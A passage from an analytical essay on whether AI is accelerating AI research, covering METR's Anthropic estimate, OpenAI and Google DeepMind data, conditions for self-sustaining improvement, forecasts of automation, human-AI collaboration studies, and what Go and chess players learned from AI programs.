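That figure would be about 2.7 if methods had already been improving tenfold a year, which is another estimate in the paper. Either Anthropic's research on methods has sped up much more than twofold, or part of the rise in its index has a narrower cause, such as training aimed at the kinds of task the index contains.

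### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can make its models improve faster just by scaling up its training runs more quickly. METR had records of the training compute Anthropic used in many areas of its work, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other explanations remain, such as more staff, better data, more chips for experiments or a good new training method.

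METR nevertheless attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it describes this estimate as very uncertain. It thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

Suppose the pace has doubled and 80 percent of the increase is due to AI. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast. Greenblatt's formulas for converting uplift into speedup then imply a researcher uplift of about 2.5 to 3.5, depending on whether larger training runs count separately. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would allow an uplift of about 1.4 to 6. The top of that range is about half the 12-fold gain that staff reported in informal polls.

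Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In the same statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

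Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's figure for September, reported by Business Today. A person may still choose the goal of such work and check the result. But even if that share used to take 26 percent of people's hours and now took none, they would get through their work only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the other 74 percent, where people are still in charge and AI helps with most of the work.

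### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Outsiders cannot reconstruct the 80 percent because of Anthropic's redactions. Even the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

The index uses tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the tasks AI companies can train models on most directly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent work than Epoch AI's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's version more closely, because coding agents matter most for starting a feedback loop. That is a good reason to use it to forecast AI research, but not to measure AI progress in general. METR adds that its index has sometimes understated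 real-world gains, so such an index could either overstate or understate progress.

The choice of comparison period may also inflate the estimated acceleration. METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate would have been 25 percent higher, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The estimate also depends on when the new trend is assumed to begin, especially with so few models to compare. In the spring of 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* reported that the slope of Anthropic's index had risen by a factor of either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the starting point chosen. It also raised the possibility that more computing power had caused the increase, which outsiders could not check at the time.

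The trend has bent upwards before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to the history of four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, notes that progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in early 2024.

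The pace had doubled once before, apparently because of a new way to train models that did not require AI to do the research. So a speedup in the index is by itself weak evidence that AI is improving AI. The case for the 80 percent depends on what METR saw inside the company and on researchers there now using AI in nearly all their work.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published figures from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They show log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In a note of 24 November 2026, METR says log-perplexity has been falling several times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This is consistent with an acceleration in AI progress, but a company can also lower log-perplexity by training a larger model on more chips. Better text prediction also doesn't improve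 performance on every task by the same amount.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

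In an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International published the interview on 29 November under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Google's 88 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent don't conflict, because the first is a share of code changes and the second is a share of research and development work. The two indexes differ in content, and Anthropic's models may have been catching up from a slow start, which would bend its line upwards while a rival's stayed straight. AI could also be helping Google's researchers a good deal while harder problems use up the gain, which would leave the index on its old trend.

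That last possibility might also reconcile Kavukcuoglu's opinion with his own company's report, since AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. Or the gains he meant may have come after October. But the October report's measurements deserve more weight for the period they cover than an opinion he gave in an interview. As of autumn 2026, there is good evidence of acceleration at Anthropic and suggestive evidence at OpenAI. Google DeepMind had found none in its own data.

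### When a speedup sustains itself

Even a firmly established doubling would not mean that the pace will double again. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs, such as staff or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this, because a company could automate all of its research and still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than its AI's abilities. Their paper shows that an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good had written that it "unquestionably" would.

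The condition has three parts. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Then:

- c is the percentage by which models become more capable when A rises by 1 percent.
- e is the percentage by which research effort rises when models become 1 percent more capable. Effort here includes the work of people, AI and chips.
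- r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort that has been needed to sustain it.

Now suppose A rises by 1 percent. Models become c percent more capable, and this adds e × c percent to research effort. But the easiest improvements are gone, so effort has to rise by 1/r percent just to keep A growing at the same rate as before. Progress speeds up only if the effort gained is larger than the effort needed:

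e × c > 1/r, or r × e × c > 1

If the product is below 1, growth slows unless someone adds staff or chips. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come relatively sooner.

Forethought's model covers the special case in which AI already does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A, and e × c is 1. The condition becomes r > 1, so each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of efficiency. While people still do part of the work, e × c will usually be smaller. If it is 0.5, r must be above 2.

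### An example on each side of the threshold

Two hypothetical companies each take 12 months to double A, and neither hires anyone or buys any chips from then on. For both, r is 1, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. A company with twice the research effort does the same work in half the time.

At the first company, each doubling brings better models that multiply research effort by 1.5. The second doubling is twice as hard as the first, so it takes 12 × 2/1.5 = 16 months. At the second company, research effort is multiplied by 2.5 each time, so the second doubling takes 12 × 2/2.5 = 9.6 months. For comparison, the table includes a company whose AI never improves its research.

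| Doubling of A | No help from AI | Effort × 1.5 per doubling | Effort × 2.5 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Third | 48 | 21.3 | 7.7 |
| Fourth | 96 | 28.4 | 6.1 |
| Fifth | 192 | 37.9 | 4.9 |
| Total | 31 years | 9.6 years | 3.4 years |

The company in the middle column is below the threshold. Its loop is running, and AI saves it more than 21 years over five doublings, but it still slows down. The company on the right is above the threshold. If conditions never changed, its doublings would become so short that infinitely many would fit into five years. Economists call this an explosion, but a real company would reach some other limit first.

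The example also shows why a doubled pace is hard to interpret. Real companies do hire people and buy chips, and a company in the middle column that did so quickly enough would appear to be accelerating. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what the pace would have been with staff and chips held constant.

### Which side AI companies are on

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out with a rough estimate, which they describe as very uncertain. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they set r at 1. From Epoch AI's data they estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points for each doubling. The threshold is then 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7,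 so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure from Anthropic's spring poll. A factor of 4 over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. They think the poll figure was very likely too high, which would make the true gain even lower, and conclude that progress was not yet sustaining itself.

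The comparison may overstate the gain from AI, because labour is only one input to research. If a fourfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 4^0.55, or about 2.1, as in Greenblatt's formula, the gain falls to about 5 percent per point.

But the threshold could easily be lower than 15 percent. One estimate listed in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, between the two versions of the gain. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

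An average since early 2025 is also a poor guide to the newest models, and the authors expect the gain per point to be increasing. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. A true doubling within 4.5 points of progress would meet the 15 percent threshold if labour were all that mattered. A doubling within 2.5 points would meet it even after the correction for chips. The polls are far too weak to show that such a doubling happened. A better survey would measure the extra gain from each new model rather than the total gain from AI.

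The calculation is good evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself on average up to the spring of 2026, unless efficiency was growing much faster than threefold a year. Nobody outside the companies has the numbers to tell whether it was still too weak in the autumn.

### How a loop can stall

A company that crosses the threshold could later fall back below it. AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt" that fades. Suppose a training run has two costs of 50 units each and AI can reduce only one of them. Even if AI removes that cost entirely, the total falls from 100 to 50, so efficiency doubles once and then stops rising. Some costs also can't fall below a certain level. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

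Limited computing power can stall the loop by making researchers wait for experiments, and also because some methods save compute only in very large training runs. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that pretraining methods had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, a better method is useless until the company has enough chips to benefit from it, so research can't outpace the supply of chips for long. But companies have been buying ever more chips, so the pattern might instead reflect how little reason they have had to look for methods that work without them.

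The loop might also speed up only part of AI progress. A model could get much better at optimising programs, where a computer can check every attempt, and this would be enough to keep the loop going. But the loop might do little for skills that are harder to check, such as judging which line of research will matter. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. METR's finding fits this, since it applies to well-specified tasks and METR was less sure about other tasks.

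Better models, however, also bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to better models. The 15 percent threshold leaves this out, so a company whose research loop is too weak by itself could keep accelerating for as long as customers and investors paid for the chips. The authors expect this larger loop to be slower. METR saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that view.

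### What assistance does to dates

A speedup that depends on people can still bring advanced AI much closer. If a milestone is eight years away at the old pace and AI permanently doubles that pace, the milestone arrives in four years. But the share of the work that people must do limits how fast progress can go, however good the AI becomes. If the limit is three times the old pace, the milestone will take at least two years and eight months.

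Full automation removes that limit, but it may change the date of the milestone less than expected. Suppose the milestone takes eight doublings of A, each of which used to take 12 months. If AI has doubled the pace at a company that still needs its people, the company reaches the milestone in 48 months. A fully automated company like the one in the right-hand column of the table, whose first doubling takes 12 months, reaches it in 50 months.

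The two companies would differ much more in how fast they progress just before and after the milestone. The first company takes 24 months for the last four doublings before it, and the automated one takes less than 15. For the next four, the first company needs another 24 months and the automated one needs 6. Forecasts that give only a date for some level of AI don't show this difference.

Full automation is a milestone that AI assistance helps a company reach sooner. A company could spend several years below the threshold, with people involved in every project, and still reach full automation in half the time it would have taken without AI. Whether progress then keeps accelerating on its own depends mostly on r, the return to research, which could be too low for that.

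### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasters expected less acceleration in 2026 than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to thezvi, who adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's figure covers only the effect of AI, so it should be compared with the 1.67 derived earlier, not with METR's 2. He could still be right, because at the bottom of METR's range AI would account for a speedup of about 1.2. Redwood's doubt about a fourfold uplift at Anthropic is better supported than his forecast, since the pace measured six months later suggests an uplift of roughly 2.5 to 3.5.

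Anthropic's public account also lagged behind events. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. KSL reports that METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time. By mid-autumn, Anthropic put the speedup at a factor of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

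METR had asked for longer-range forecasts in August 2025. Experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8 percent. Scores on a capability index rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so Anthropic's 1.9-fold speedup can be compared with that tripling. It is nearly half the increase needed, with more than two years left. Both estimates now look low, although the forecasts were about effective compute itself, and one company's index may not be typical.

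*METR Time Horizons* reported that the length of task models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every 3.5 months. One of the post's three trends was a scenario in which the doubling time rose to seven months by the end of 2026. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months. Progress had not slowed, but it also had not accelerated further, as some people expected it to once models learned to plan and correct their own errors.

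People also overestimate AI at times. The economists and machine learning specialists in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save individual developers nearly 40 percent of their time, but it slowed them down. A year later, experts underestimated the pace of a whole company. Models improved a great deal in between, and assuming that AI's effect was steadier than it was would explain both errors.

Forecasts of full automation still differ by years. Kwa's simple model, which METR published in February 2026, projected that 99 percent of AI research would be automated by about 2032. In May, Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. After METR's investigation came out, Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data on who does its research. If it continued, Claude would lead the work by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all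 of it by the end of that year. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

The shortest of these forecasts assume that AI will take over the last tasks as quickly as it took over the first. But companies probably hand over the easiest work first, so the share of work led by Claude could rise quickly from 26 to 80 percent and then stay there for years if only people do the remaining fifth well.

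## Whether people still add to what AI does alone

AI researchers disagree about how long people will keep doing part of the work better than AI, and about whether companies should try to keep people involved.

### Two views of the human share

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argue that companies should build AI that does research with people, which they call co-improvement. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and study errors together, and both should get better at the work. Weston and Foerster contrast this with self-improvement, in which people build a first system that then improves without them.

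Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster because AI can't yet run its own development, and because people and AI are currently good at different things. Major advances in AI have often needed a new method and new data together. The neural network AlexNet, for example, learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers found these combinations only after many dead ends, so anything that helps them search better should help them find the next one sooner. Weston and Foerster also point out that models improved at coding because companies worked hard on it. They propose a similar effort for research collaboration, with benchmarks to measure it and training data to improve it.

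They think co-improvement would be safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to steer. An autonomous system that set out to "solve AI" might have a goal that leaves out what people need.

The paper offers arguments but no experiments, and one of its concessions weakens the argument about speed. Weston and Foerster accept that AI will eventually surpass people by a large margin at every measurable task, yet they want people always to be a necessary part of decisions. People could still be necessary then because they have authority, but their skill would no longer make the research faster.

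The opposing view is that the human share keeps shrinking until the "raised" intelligence is just the machine's. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that the human role is narrowing at each step. Once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. Once AI can run the experiments, people will mostly choose among them. Favaro and Clark think people are still better at choosing, but they say research taste may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

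If they are right, a builder's effective intelligence could be highest when she no longer contributes anything, because the definition counts everything she can do with her tools, even what the tools would do just as well without her.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Researcher uplift is the difference between a person's performance with and without AI, and a gain is called augmentation. Human-AI synergy also requires the person and AI together to outperform the AI alone.

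Suppose an engineer has to decide whether each of 100 failed training runs is worth restarting. Alone, she would get 70 decisions right and the AI would get 90. When they work together, she sees the AI's answers and overrules 15 of them. She corrects five mistakes but changes ten correct answers to wrong ones, so together they get 85 right.

Working with the AI, she scores 85, which is better than her 70 alone but worse than the AI's 90 alone. Their joint score would rise above 90, which would be synergy, if she corrected more of the AI's answers than she spoiled. She could do that without being better than the AI overall, as long as she could tell when it was likely to be wrong.

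### What hundreds of experiments find

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from experiments on people working with AI, mostly older systems that did not generate text or images. They expressed each result as a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which, apart from a small correction for small samples, is

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

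People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, asked the same question about generative AI. This time AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the figures, and the agents will add new studies as they appear. By 26 October the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. The pattern was the same:

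| Comparison | g in 2024 | g in October 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. A g of −0.35 means the average pair of person and AI does better than only about 36 percent of the results from the better of the two working alone.

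AI helped people most when the AI alone was better than the person alone, mainly in decision tasks. In tasks that involved creating something, people and AI performed about equally well on their own. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, and paid online crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as leads for future experiments, because the conditions overlap across studies and a difference that seems to come from one may come from another.

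The synergy finding is less secure than the augmentation finding. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the results varied widely. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than AI builders have now.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair is then compared with the higher score. An employer who must choose between the person and the AI in advance can't count on getting that higher score. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller than 0.35, but correcting for the bias is unlikely to reveal a large gain.

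These results fit the view that people increasingly get in the way of better machines. They also fit Weston and Foerster's complaint that developers have put too little effort into making AI a good collaborator. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly call for new ways for people and AI to work together.

In an experiment closer to AI research, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026) asked people to reproduce the results of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. People with an AI agent took less than half as long as people without one. The real gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit before the person finished.

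On CORE-Bench, a benchmark of similar tasks, the best agents working alone now score between 97 and 100 percent, which leaves a person little to add. But five of the agents reported an average confidence of only 32 percent while succeeding in 93 percent of their runs. Their confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures, so someone who needs to be sure of a particular result still has to check it.

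### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

Agents at OpenAI fail much more often than that on the company's own research tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, their unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The rates differ greatly by type of work. These are some of those that OpenAI gave in November, including two reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

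| Task | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

For broader categories of work, the rates were 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work an agent had apparently completed could also contain mistakes that took a person a lot of effort to correct.

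Infobae reports that OpenAI warns part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The success rate will rise even with the same model if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent, but if they now trust agents with harder tasks, the improvement is larger than the figures show.

A success rate of 46 percent leaves people plenty to add. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take her three hours, or 30 hours in total. She gives all of them to an agent, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand. If her checks catch every failure, her week changes like this as the agent improves:

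| Tasks the agent gets right | Her hours | Speedup over working alone | Tasks finished only because of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 8 of 10 | 11 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Her speedup is greatest in the last row, where the agent could do the work without her and she spends five hours checking output that has no mistakes. A large uplift is therefore poor evidence that people still add to what AI does alone. The high figures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff surveys could come from staff and the model both contributing a lot, or from a model that would do nearly as well alone.

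OpenAI is still some way from the last row. Fortune (2026), citing the company's September figures, reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Infobae reports that people at Anthropic also supervised the work that Claude "leads", and that none of the tasks measured ran fully autonomously.

### Where the ideas come from

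OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central and said models had helped implement those ideas.

Their answers had changed by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

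This is weak evidence about who had the ideas. People tend to remember their own contributions best, and it is hard to say who had an idea that came out of a long conversation. This bias would lead researchers to give AI too little credit, so those who did credit Codex are more convincing than those who didn't. The idea that worked only after Codex's change is also a plausible case of synergy, since neither the researcher nor Codex came up with all of it.

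The researchers still thought they were better than their agents at judging which ideas deserve attention. One of them had no confidence that this would last.

The team that built Atria Dawn, a language model for research and engineering, published a more detailed record. *Atria Dawn* (2026) covers 769 tasks by 56 people who built the model, nearly all done with the help of AI. People made the final choice in about 86 percent of decisions about methods and 93 percent of those about goals. In 55 percent of decisions about methods, a person chose an option that AI had proposed. AI seldom proposed goals, and most of its suggestions were variations within a direction that a researcher had already set.

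A person can make the final choice without improving it, since someone who approves every suggestion without reading it would also count as the person who chose. Records of what happened when work got stuck are more informative. Of 588 tasks that ran into a difficulty, people got the work moving again in 76 percent and agents recovered by themselves in 23 percent. People rarely took over, and mostly supplied missing context, clarified what they wanted, diagnosed the problem or changed the method.

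These figures rely on participants' memories, and some of the agents might have recovered if people had waited longer. But the figures are good evidence that people were still adding something in the summer of 2026, much of it knowledge that the agents lacked. The paper describes agents needing similar diagnoses again on later tasks. What an agent learned from a failure stayed in that session or its records, while the researchers remembered it and used it on later tasks.

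That advantage could disappear if models learn to retain experience, or if companies write more of it down. Over four weeks of the project, the typical number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5, though the share of problems that needed a person may not have fallen.

### Who picks the better next step

Anthropic has compared people with AI on research judgement more directly. Favaro and Clark describe a test based on real sessions from January to March 2026, in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It had four steps:

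1. Find a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the session back before it recovered.
2. Show a model only the work up to that moment.
3. Ask the model what it would do next.
4. Have a separate copy of Claude, which can see how the session turned out, judge whether the model or the researcher suggested the better step.

Across 129 such moments, the best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

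But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so a 51 percent win rate is not impressive. The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, partly to check whether the judge was biased. The models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time there. A judge that always preferred Claude would not have produced that result, though a milder bias is possible.

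Neither set is a random sample of research decisions, so the test can't show who has better judgement overall. The two figures do suggest how common detours would have to be for Claude to come out ahead. If detours make up a share p of all decisions, Claude wins more than half of them when

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5

Claude would win more often than researchers only if p, the share of decisions in which researchers go wrong, were above about 0.68. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is better evidence than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments.

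The same numbers leave room for synergy. If half of all decisions were detours, Claude would have the better suggestion 42 percent of the time. A researcher who always followed it would lose more often than she gained, but if she could recognise when its suggestion was better, she would make better decisions than either of them alone. Nobody tested whether researchers have this skill, which the engineer with the failed training runs lacked.

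AI has moved much further ahead of people on tasks where the goal and the measure of success are fixed. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a longer test, Anthropic had agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share they closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves.

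People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so their work mattered. Even with that work, the 97 percent overstated how useful the agents' result was, because it did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Teams that can't keep up with their own AI

Most AI research is done in teams, and a gain for each person may not add up to a gain for the team. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The teams could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, and an observer sat with each team.

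All three teams said AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it. The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may have made some of those decisions privately, or the observers may have been too busy to note them.

Team members also worked with AI in separate conversations that their colleagues couldn't see. In one team, Claude drafted a summary full of unexplained acronyms that the rest of the team struggled to understand. One participant called AI a multiplier for personal work, "not team work". Another team decided to design its experiment without AI.

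If four people each produce three times as much, each has three times as much of the others' work to read. AI therefore adds coordination work even when every individual output is good. Sankaran and Banerjee suggest tools that share context between colleagues and pause so the team can evaluate a result before building on it, but they haven't tested any.

A separate AI pipeline received the same problem and wrote a complete draft on its own. Nobody scored its paper or the teams' papers, so the study can't show whether people improved on AI alone. No team worked without AI either, and the short deadline could have caused many of the same problems. The study is most useful as an account of how a team might fail to benefit from faster members.

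## Whether people learn from AI or come to depend on it

Go and chess are good places to look for skills people keep after studying with AI. The best programs have long been stronger than any person, and players can study with them before a serious game. They can't use a computer during the game, so their moves show what they can do on their own.

### What Go professionals learned

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion. Developers released other superhuman programs in 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, compared professional play before and after. They used a program called KataGo to assess more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. For each one, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they made, and after the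 move KataGo would have chosen:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player whose move leaves a 49 percent chance of winning, when KataGo's would have left 52 percent, scores 97.

The quality of Go players' moves barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Novel moves, meaning the first in each game to produce a sequence nobody had recorded before, improved by about 1.1 points. They had been about 0.6 points worse than ordinary moves and were now only 0.1 points worse. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

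A gain of 0.6 points per move can make a large difference over a game. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. If the gains simply added up, then by move 60 a player at the new standard would have about a 68 percent chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent at the old standard, instead of 50 percent. This is only a rough estimate, because win rates don't add up exactly.

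Shin and colleagues found that the professionals' gain can't all have come from memorising the programs' recommended moves without understanding them. About 60 percent of the moves differed from KataGo's recommendation, and those improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommended line.

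The study has no comparison group of professionals who never trained with AI, so it can't rule out another cause. But the timing suggests that AI was responsible, and the estimates account for differences between players, so the rise isn't just a stronger generation replacing a weaker one. Most likely, the programs exposed players to good moves they had traditionally been taught to ignore, and the players then explored further on their own. In Go, at least, Yudkowsky seems to be wrong that better tools leave their users' own thinking about as good as before.

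### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

The Go players worked out for themselves what to learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that corresponded to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games. They then turned each remaining pattern into a set of puzzles.

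Four chess grandmasters, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the smallest gain was one puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

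Schut and colleagues suggest that the players' rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, had kept them from considering some good moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's planned line gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop because the trade left the opponent's king vulnerable. The grandmaster who studied that idea had solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand, and solved two of four new ones afterwards. But one player who found AlphaZero's move before being taught the idea behind it missed the right move in a new puzzle afterwards. Others mentioned the right move in their notes but chose a different one.

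This is weaker evidence than the Go study. Nobody attempted both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so the second set may have been easier, or the players may have improved through practice alone. The study also didn't test whether the players remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them. Still, it plausibly shows that people at the top of their field can learn something from a few examples of a machine's play.

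### Why research may be different

This kind of learning is harder in AI research than in chess. The rules of chess never change, and a player can use a program to check within seconds whether a move was good. An AI builder who chooses an experiment may wait days for a result, which may be too noisy to show whether the choice was right. She also can't go back and spend the same week on a different experiment. By the time she has learned which experiments tend to work, the models may have changed enough to make some of that knowledge obsolete.

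Players also have a strong reason to learn, because they will have to play without the program. A builder usually keeps her AI, so she can get results without understanding how it produced them.

Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that a chess computer replaces a player's opponent, while a coding assistant can replace the learner's own effort. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka, who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to weaker players, and players at world-champion level did not improve. Those computers were older than AlphaZero-style programs, so the best players may have had less to learn from them.

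### A trial on learning to program

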